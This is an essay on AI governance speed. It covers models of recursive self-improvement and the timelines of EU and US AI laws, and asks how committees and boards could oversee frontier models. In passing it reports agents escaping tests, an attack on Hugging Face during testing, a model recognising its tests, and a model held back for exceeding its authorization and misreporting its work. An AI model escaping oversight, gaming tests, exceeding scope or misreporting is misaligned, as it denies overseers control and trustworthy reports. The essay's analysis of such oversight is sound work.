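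Chan and colleagues call this balance the returns to research effort, or r. Roughly, r is how many times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. When r is 1, better software adds just enough researchers to offset the growing difficulty, and progress continues at a steady rate. Above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and below 1 it comes later. Davidson's four-paper case corresponds to an r of about 2.4 and his eight-paper case to about 0.7.

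Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates the paper uses, looked at past progress in three subfields of AI research and arrived at central values between 1.2 and 1.9. To see what such values imply, Chan and colleagues write software quality as A and model its growth as

dA/dt = c·A^(1 + λ − β)

where c is a constant, λ measures how much additional research labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r. Averaged across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The growth rate therefore rises with A to the power of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality makes progress about 31% faster, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long.

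The calculation starts at full automation, when AI does all the research, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, software would improve about 14-fold in those 17 months. In the accelerating case, it would improve 512-fold, and the next doubling would take about 12 days. An 18-month response time, slow but perhaps tolerable at the start, would outlast the entire acceleration.

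The inputs to this calculation are very uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for r run from about 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so r may well be below 1 in two of the three subfields. The data also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, and some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Economists have also tested this type of model on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in this scenario.

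### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered, invented and argued over between 1925 and 2025 had happened in ten years. In this scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

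MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that events would speed up but people's thinking would not. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course, only faster. Instead, it would be as if a century lasted its normal length but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The two quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis and believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

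Institutions also have fixed schedules. During the Covid pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice. In the calculation, the doubling time shrinks while the response time stays the same. The authors expect AI advisers to help, but they think human brains and institutional schedules will still limit how quickly institutions can respond.

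The comparison covers technology in general, so it is a stronger claim than one about a speed-up in AI research alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a decade is likely. They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster, so overall research effort will surge once AI's share rivals the human one. They accept that mathematics would speed up more than drug development, which has to wait for experiments. Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They say that even AI far more capable than people might not greatly accelerate other technologies, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. If so, a legislature might face an extremely capable AI system long before it faced many new inventions.

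### What could slow the loop

In 2023, Davidson considered the computing power bottleneck the strongest objection. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and a million additional researchers would have to share the same computers. Chan and colleagues accept that the loop could not take off if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments do have to grow that way. Small experiments sometimes predict full-scale results well, but some methods show their value only in large models. Davidson thought that abundant AI labour could make better use of the available computing power, for example by catching bugs before an experiment ran and stopping it as soon as the result was clear.

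Data may also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, according to work that Chan and colleagues cite. Models can generate their own training data where a computer can check the results. This works better for AI research than for biology, where feedback comes from slow, costly experiments. METR's November tests suggest that parts of AI research may have the same problem, since nobody can automatically check whether a research question is good.

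A few tasks that resist automation could delay everything else, as could long training runs, which can take three months or more. A company could train for a shorter time and accept a smaller improvement, or keep improving the same model without starting again. Nobody knows how much such workarounds would help. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

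*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Cunningham and others, examines when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI could keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power from outside. Chan and colleagues, who cite the paper, conclude that productivity gains have not reached the necessary level, though newer systems are probably approaching it. METR's later finding of a doubled pace is compatible with this, because a company can go twice as fast with AI's help while still depending on more staff and chips.

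Ord points out that models like the one above treat improvement as continuous, but a real loop proceeds in rounds. Someone has to design and train each new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If no round can take less than, say, a week, even huge gains per round won't produce the vertical curve that some accounts describe. He thinks such a minimum is very likely.

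In one sketch of how AI could develop, progress speeds up as AI replaces human researchers, continues at a fast but steady rate once machines do all the work, and eventually levels off. A waiting period like Anthropic's directly affects the generation time, because each round that depends on a new model must last at least as long as the wait.

Ord does not find this very reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, the world would still get a decade of progress every year. He also shows that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether an explosion is under way, because the answer depends on the whole curve. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would look explosive, yet that pattern could continue without the curve ever becoming vertical. A government that waits for proof may therefore not act until the outcome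 is obvious to everybody.

### How much time each outcome leaves

Forecasts of when AI might do most AI research differ mainly in how they extend the recent trend. METR's note extrapolates the long-run doubling time of six to seven months to forecast a horizon of one working month in 2030. Chan and colleagues extend the faster trend since 2024 and tentatively forecast that AI will handle projects of several months by mid-2028. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation from METR's Anthropic report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* instead predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error accounts for a sizable part of spending on computing power.

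The forecasting model of the AI Futures group, whose leaders wrote *AI 2027*, includes a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. METR's note reports that changing this setting alone can move the arrival of an AI system that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for choosing its value.

If time horizons go back to doubling every seven months, they will grow sixfold during an 18-month response. That is uncomfortable, but a regulator that updates the tests every year or two could probably keep its rules relevant. A 40-month response is much worse, because time horizons would grow 52-fold. If they double every four months, even an institution that responds in 18 months would need rules that don't depend on how capable the models are, or officials who can change the details themselves.

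Under Ord's plain tenfold speed-up, 18 months would contain 15 years of progress at the earlier pace. Anthropic's 14-day wait would contain nearly five months of such progress, and a 90-day wait about two and a half years. Society could still use public debate to decide what it wants from AI, but not to respond to individual models.

If r stays above 1 after full automation and no bottleneck intervenes, progress will keep accelerating, so the first few months will be the slowest. A legislature that began work on the day AI took over the research would finish after progress had become ten times faster. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their measures beforehand. If r is below 1, the acceleration fades. Davidson warned that there could still be a temporary period of tenfold progress first, and officials would have no reliable way to distinguish that period from the start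 of an explosion.

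## Legislatures and public debate

The 18-month response in the hospital example would be fast for a real AI law. The European Union could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until more than five years after it proposed its AI Act. American states have moved faster, partly by requiring less of companies. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

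### The EU AI Act from proposal to fines

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, started early, publishing a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposing the AI Act in April 2021. The Act then needed the agreement of the Council, where national governments sit, and the elected Parliament. The governments settled their position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 and political agreement followed that December.

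OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the governments adopted their position. That position left the detailed rules for general-purpose AI to a later decision. Parliament then added duties for the developers of the underlying models, and the negotiators kept a version of those duties in the December deal.

The EU took about 12 months from ChatGPT's release to agree on rules for such models. Legal checks, final votes and publication took nearly eight more, until the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could fine them only from 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Of those months, 32 came after the politicians had reached a deal, so in this case, at least, bargaining was not the main cause of delay. At the four-month doubling rate, a capability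 would double eight times in those 32 months.

Part of the wait gave developers time to document models they were already selling, and gave the Commission time to hire people who could test them. But days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Those powers include evaluating models, restricting access to them, and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

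So far the Commission has mostly used its powers to ask questions. On 6 November, nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about agents that had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that Brussels had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Even a regulator with full legal powers can struggle to find out what has happened. A group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament has since asked EU leaders to escalate to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter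 #115*, they also want the EU to be able to verify what developers declare about their models, since the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

The European Union's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to apply in August 2026 but have been delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes this to delays in writing the technical standards companies would follow to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would check them. The rules will now apply to hiring software and similar systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from 2 August 2028.

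Delaying part of the Act took eight months, compared with three years to adopt it. The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained 2026*, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Changing dates is easier than writing a law, but the approaching deadline probably sped up the process too.

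The Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to whether the standards were ready. The final text sets fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. With fixed dates, the rules may again apply before the standards are finished, but the Commission's version would have let a slow standards committee delay a law that Parliament had already passed.

Lawmakers used the same amendment to respond to a new harm. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, made thousands of fake nude images of real people, some of them children. HuffPost Greece's *Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* (2026) traces the EU's ban on such "nudification" systems to that scandal. The ban applied from 2 December, about 11 months later. This is fast for the EU, but the harm was easy to see, hardly anyone would defend it, and a suitable bill was already moving through Parliament.

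NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU the day after the ban began. One day is too short a test, but The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) describes a problem that will take longer to fix. It reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. The Commission's guidelines on what the ban covers were also still in draft, with comments open until January.

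### State laws in America

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for something risky. Experts he had asked for advice reported in June 2025, and exactly a year after the veto he signed Wiener's SB 53, a frontier AI law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It took effect in January 2026.

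The second attempt produced a law that the governor would sign, and expert advice shaped it. The law was also weaker, because publishing a safety plan is less demanding than being able to shut a model down. Whether the extra year improved the law depends on whether SB 1047's stricter duties would have worked, which the veto left untested.

New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Amodei, Illinois followed with SB 315 in early 2026.

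State legislatures introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national rulebook, cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). With fifty legislatures at work, one is likely to act soon, and the others can copy what it did.

But passing a law quickly does not guarantee that it takes effect quickly. Colorado, years ahead of most legislatures, adopted a broad AI act in May 2024 and then postponed it. In May 2026, before the act had applied to anyone, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects that the new version drops many of the safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends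 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Detailed rules and standards

A statute usually leaves the technical details to an agency or a standards body, which can take longer than the legislature did. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 58 workplace-safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010. They took between 15 months and 19 years, and more than seven years on average. Officials and outside experts blamed the procedural steps that Congress, presidents and courts had added since 1980, along with changing priorities and strict court review of new standards.

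AI rules are too new to have a comparable average. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, includes one figure from Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. He says the international standard on AI risk management took four to five years, which he considers far too long. He represents companies that would have to follow such standards, but the EU's experience with late standards also suggests that the process is too slow.

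| Measure | Start of count | Adopted | Takes effect | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 5 years 3 months to fines |
| EU AI Act, hiring and similar uses | Proposal, April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Proposal, April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
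| EU nudification ban | Grok scandal, early 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 | about 11 months |
| California, SB 1047 to SB 53 | First bill, February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 23 months |
| California, SB 53 alone | Bill, January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| US workplace-safety standards | Start of rulemaking | – | – | over 7 years on average |
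| ISO/IEC AI risk-management standard | Start of drafting | – | – | 4 to 5 years |

Most of these counts start when somebody proposed a rule, so they leave out the time it took to notice the problem. They also cover very different measures. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do, while the EU's high-risk rules require them to redesign products.

### The case for taking time

Defenders of slow lawmaking argue that at least some of this time is useful. In *Solidarity, Not Speed, for AI Governance*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Poggiali (2025) argues for "strategic slowness". She works on digital democracy at the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, which was launching an advisory group on AI and elections. She argues that powerful people use speed to get around the institutions that hold them to account, and that consultation takes time because it includes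 people whom a faster process would leave out. Her model is the World Wide Web Consortium, where companies, technologists and government worked out open standards for the early web.

The example supports consultation better than it supports slowness, since the consortium's members wanted their products to work together and so had good reason to agree. Poggiali also admits that nobody managed to create a democratic model for social media and that governments have been trying to catch up ever since. She takes this as a reason to deliberate better about AI, but a critic could take it as evidence that deliberation falls behind when companies move first.

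In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a master's student in public policy at Oxford, argues that slow processes expose risks that rushed ones miss. For example, Chinese authorities introduced Covid-tracking apps quickly, and false positives confined people who had no effective way to challenge them. She doesn't defend every delay, and suggests that elected representatives set the broad limits and let expert bodies decide technical questions within them. Her title refers to a Pentagon directive of January 2026 requiring the armed forces to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. That is a deadline for using AI, so it is weak evidence of how fast anyone can regulate it.

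Neither essay presents measurements, but the history of the AI laws gives their argument some support. If the EU had adopted its Act in the autumn of 2022, the law would have contained almost nothing about the models that were widely used by the following spring. Because the process was slow, Parliament could still correct the omission before the law was final. This success depended on the lucky timing of ChatGPT's release. A slow legislature will sometimes benefit from waiting, but if the technology keeps changing, there will be further developments after the law is finished that legislators did not foresee.

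Long consultation did not prevent every error. European officials spent years on the AI Act and still set a deadline that the standards bodies and several governments could not meet.

Defenders also say that people obey rules more readily when they helped make them. This is plausible, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with it, but companies may also support a law because it requires little of them. The AI laws are too recent to show whether consultation improves compliance.

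### Citizens' assemblies

Governments can also consult the public directly. A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery to hear expert briefings and make recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers ask a larger sample the same questions before and after discussion to see how opinions change.

Several citizens' juries have dealt with AI. In 2019 researchers in England ran two, each with 18 members who met for five days, on whether an AI system should explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. For medical uses, the jurors preferred accuracy. In other areas, such as recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy. The jurors took only a week to draw this distinction, which a lawmaker would miss by writing one rule on explanations for every use of AI.

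In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta, which makes chatbots, paid for the forum. Majorities in all four countries accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a machine.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them online, then trained a model on the result. In the developers' own tests, the model was as capable as a comparison model trained on Anthropic's principles and showed less bias on nine social dimensions. This is the clearest measured effect of public input on an AI system, but the participants did not deliberate together.

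None of these exercises tested whether public deliberation leads to better laws. They do suggest that people can consider a well-defined question in a week or over a few weekends. Organising the event and getting a government to use the result take longer. Belgium convened 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI over three weekends between February and April 2024, during its presidency of the Council. The negotiators had settled the AI Act two months before the panel first met.

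### Amodei's case for haste

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, three months before his first essay on pacing, Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Two hobbits try to rouse him while an army cuts down his forest. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He grants that governments have grave powers and are usually right not to rush to use them, but he worries that even the early measures of 2026 are at least a year behind the technology.

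Amodei then explains why Anthropic had not asked for stricter laws sooner. In 2023 and 2024, he says, the company faced the Collingridge dilemma: it expected serious dangers but knew too little about them to say what a good law would require. It supported transparency laws instead, hoping that the information they produced would help legislators write better laws later. Amodei thinks it is now time to write those laws, largely because Anthropic's Mythos model showed how much damage AI could do to computer security. He wants rules modelled on aviation regulation, with compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants the government to be able to block models that fail.

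This history makes the Treebeard comparison less damaging than it sounds. If Amodei is right that nobody could have written a good law in 2023, then legislators who waited were sensible, whatever their reasons. What remains is a narrower complaint, and I think a stronger one—

that once the evidence arrives, a legislature may still need years to act on it. The EU's 32 months between deal and fines are a good example.

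Amodei is also lobbying. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised substantial funding to promote it. A large company could afford compulsory testing more easily than a new competitor could. According to Mondaq, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that he was suspicious of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for regulation, and warned of "moat digging". His suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about whether Congress is slow.

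### Speed or political will

Legislatures can act very quickly. On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. On 10 April, 26 days later, Parliament voted 119 to 1 to ban most semi-automatic weapons. In Britain, ministers introduced a bill on 14 July 2014 to make phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications, and it became law three days later.

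The British case also shows the risk of legislating in haste, since the High Court ruled a year later that parts of the act were incompatible with EU law. New Zealand's law was easier to write because it was already clear what a semi-automatic rifle was and what a ban would involve. An emergency AI law would first have to define what counts as a dangerous model.

Still, a parliament that can legislate in three days is not inherently slow, and many leaders in Washington did not want to legislate at all. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and a series of warnings from industry insiders, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the AI companies "can self-police". President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also reports that John Barrasso,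 the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote.

Two weeks later Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that needs no debate but that any senator can stop. The bill would have created a safety board with access to new models at least 45 days before release. It would also have required developers to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, objected that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

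That is the argument for deliberation, and it had some force because the bill was so new that it did not yet have a number. Cruz said he was working on a bill of his own. But he also thought Warner's bill gave the board too much power, and he wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether a senator wants more time to get a law right or would rather not have the law, but one test is whether he uses the time. The Senate also blocked another September bill, from the Republican John Kennedy, that would have required developers to install a way for humans to shut their systems down, as Giella (2026) recounts in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

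The federal government acted faster when it wanted to prevent regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

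Political will was therefore the larger obstacle in Congress in 2026, but it also takes time to change, because elections come on fixed dates. In November voters gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The new members take their seats in January 2027, six months after the Hugging Face attack. Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto", and the Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities in both chambers needed to override him. Unless enough Republicans join them or Trump changes his mind, opponents of regulation can block it until January 2029. Senator Bernie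 Sanders thinks Trump might change his mind, and told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that the president "changes his mind every day".

The sponsors of the leading House bill have not agreed on how far it should limit state AI laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would limit what states may require of developers. After the election, Trahan outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected to the three-year freeze because it would take power away from the legislatures that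 had acted while Congress had not. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a December panel, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

In the EU, by contrast, governments and Parliament agreed within about a year of ChatGPT's release to regulate general-purpose models. Most of the delay came afterwards, from phase-in periods, missing standards and understaffed regulators. More political will might have shortened some of that delay, since governments decide how many people a regulator can hire, but standards committees would still have needed more than a month to finish.

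A disaster could quickly create the political will to legislate. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, told reporters in September that if a "catastrophic event" involving AI happened before the election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. New Zealand's example suggests that the Senate could pass something within weeks. But a law passed after a catastrophe could only prevent later ones, and senators would have little time to consult people who could point out its mistakes.

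## Committees, boards and outside evaluators

An existing committee can meet the day a danger appears, without waiting for legislators to pass a bill. Many proposals therefore leave decisions about particular models to a company board, a scientific panel or a team of outside assessors. The effectiveness of such a body depends on what it knows and whether its decisions are binding.

Suppose five people have 14 days to decide whether the company from the earlier example may use its newly trained model to build the next one. They need to know how the model behaved in tests and in internal use, including anything the staff would rather not disclose. Some of them must be able to tell a good test result from one the model produced because it recognised the test. They should be able to refuse without losing their jobs or savings. They also need a rule for reaching a decision, and the company has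 to comply with that decision.

The decision rule has to cover what happens if the committee misses its deadline. If the company may go ahead after 14 days without a decision, a committee that cannot agree has in effect approved the model, and managers who want approval benefit from handing over documents late. Requiring a positive vote gives them a reason to hand the documents over early.

### Who appoints them and what they can stop

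OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 that included the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left it that September, after its first review, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns, a power OpenAI confirmed in 2025 in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Most company committees have less authority, but the power to delay a release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

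OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what work it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision, but it is unclear from her statement whether the committee had any part in it. A committee can have influence without using its veto, because managers may withdraw a model they expect the committee to refuse. Outsiders cannot tell such a committee from one that does nothing.

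Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors, and may elect a share of the directors that grows over time to a majority. They chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in May 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, a year later. They cannot veto a model's release. If they thought managers were about to release something dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which would be hard to do in 14 days. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust, a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

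President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord asks every company for a similar structure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again, and an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. Because the controls apply during training, the accord covers the period in which the Hugging Face attack happened.

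The accord is voluntary, and each company fills the posts itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. A company could therefore hire an undemanding auditor, pass the tests the two had agreed on and still comply with the accord. The accord does allow for firmer rules later. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

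The United Nations' scientific panel on AI is independent of AI companies but has no power over them. Governments agreed to create it in September 2024, and the General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. In those 17 months, a capability that doubles every four months would grow about 19-fold. That delay won't recur now that the panel exists, but the panel's job is to report on the evidence without prescribing policy. Any effect depends on governments acting on its reports, and the United States, which has authority over most of the leading developers, voted against the appointments.

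Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2026 to work on broader questions about AI, wants to fill part of this gap with a body that sets safety standards, run as a partnership between government and industry. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw the UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI, objects in Arab News that such a body would give AI companies too much influence over its finances and operation. Companies that profit from AI, she writes, "should not be the only actors assessing the risks". The objection is strong where a body decides how much risk the public must accept. It is weaker for technical standards, since few people outside the companies know enough to write them. (A body that let rivals agree to delay their products might also break competition law.)

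| Body | Who appoints it | What it can block | Recorded decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board | A model's release | Recommended changes to safety governance, September 2024 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees choose successors | Nothing directly; it elects directors | Elected Kreps, May 2024, and Hastings, May 2025 |
| Board committees under the White House Accord | Each company | No stated veto; they must see that problems are fixed | None known; accord signed September 2026 |
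| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | Nothing | None; it issues reports |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not settled | Not settled | None; still a plan in autumn 2026 |

### Whether groups decide more slowly

In *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan tested the common assumption that committees decide more slowly than individuals. Blinder had been vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, where a committee sets interest rates.

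In the main experiment, Princeton students ran the central bank of a simulated economy for 20 quarters. At some point in the first ten quarters, government spending permanently rose or fell. The students knew this would happen but not when, and random fluctuations in the figures made it hard to spot. They had to move the interest rate to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. They lost points for missing either target and another 10 points for every change in the rate, so reacting to a false alarm lowered their score. Each student played some rounds alone and others in a group of five, which decided in some rounds by majority and in others unanimously.

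The groups reacted to the change in spending about as soon as individuals did and scored about 3.5% higher. Groups that had to agree unanimously were no slower than groups that voted. In a second experiment, students had to notice when the mix of coloured balls in an electronic urn had changed, and the results were very similar. Blinder and Morgan later repeated the monetary experiment at Berkeley with groups of four and eight. The groups again did better than individuals without waiting longer, and the larger groups did only slightly better than the smaller ones.

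But Blinder and Morgan measured speed in quarters of economic data, not in minutes. A group that argued for half an hour over one quarter's figures and a student who decided in ten seconds counted as equally fast if both changed the rate in that quarter. So the experiments suggest that groups don't need more evidence than individuals before they act, but provide very little evidence about how long groups talk. The length of the discussion hardly matters when deciding whether to release a model, because an afternoon is short compared with weeks of testing, but it could matter a great deal when a swarm of agents is already attacking another company.

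Committees can meet at short notice. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee normally has eight scheduled meetings a year, but in March 2020, as Covid spread, it cut rates at two unscheduled meetings within two weeks. Its members already had the staff, the data and the legal power, so they only had to decide. A committee that meets quarterly is slow because of its schedule, which it can change.

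The result on quality is harder to apply to AI. The students all saw the same figures, had the same goal and received a score at the end. None of them risked a career by disagreeing. Directors of an AI company depend on managers for most of what they know, may disagree about how much risk is worth taking, and might never learn whether a refusal prevented harm.

Groups do worse when their members have different information. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave group members different facts about several candidates, so that they could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew. The groups mostly discussed what everybody already knew and picked the wrong person. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer when the decisive facts were scattered among members than when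 everyone had all of them. Suppose one director has heard about a strange test result and another knows that the staff switched off a monitor the same week. Neither fact is alarming alone, and the board may never put them together.

Members may also keep their doubts to themselves. The psychologist Irving Janis called this groupthink, though later researchers found only mixed support for his full theory. His best-known case is President Kennedy's decision to back the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, opposed the plan in a memo but said little in the meetings, and the president's brother told him to stop pressing his objections. Kennedy changed his procedure before the missile crisis of 1962. He told advisers to challenge every proposal and stayed away from some meetings so that they would speak freely. They settled on a naval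 blockade in less than a week, so encouraging dissent did not make the group too slow to act.

### A board that acted in a day

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board used their legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. A non-profit then controlled OpenAI, and most of the directors had no financial stake in the company, which is roughly the independence that reformers ask for.

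Altman's dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. By 22 November the company had announced a deal for his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

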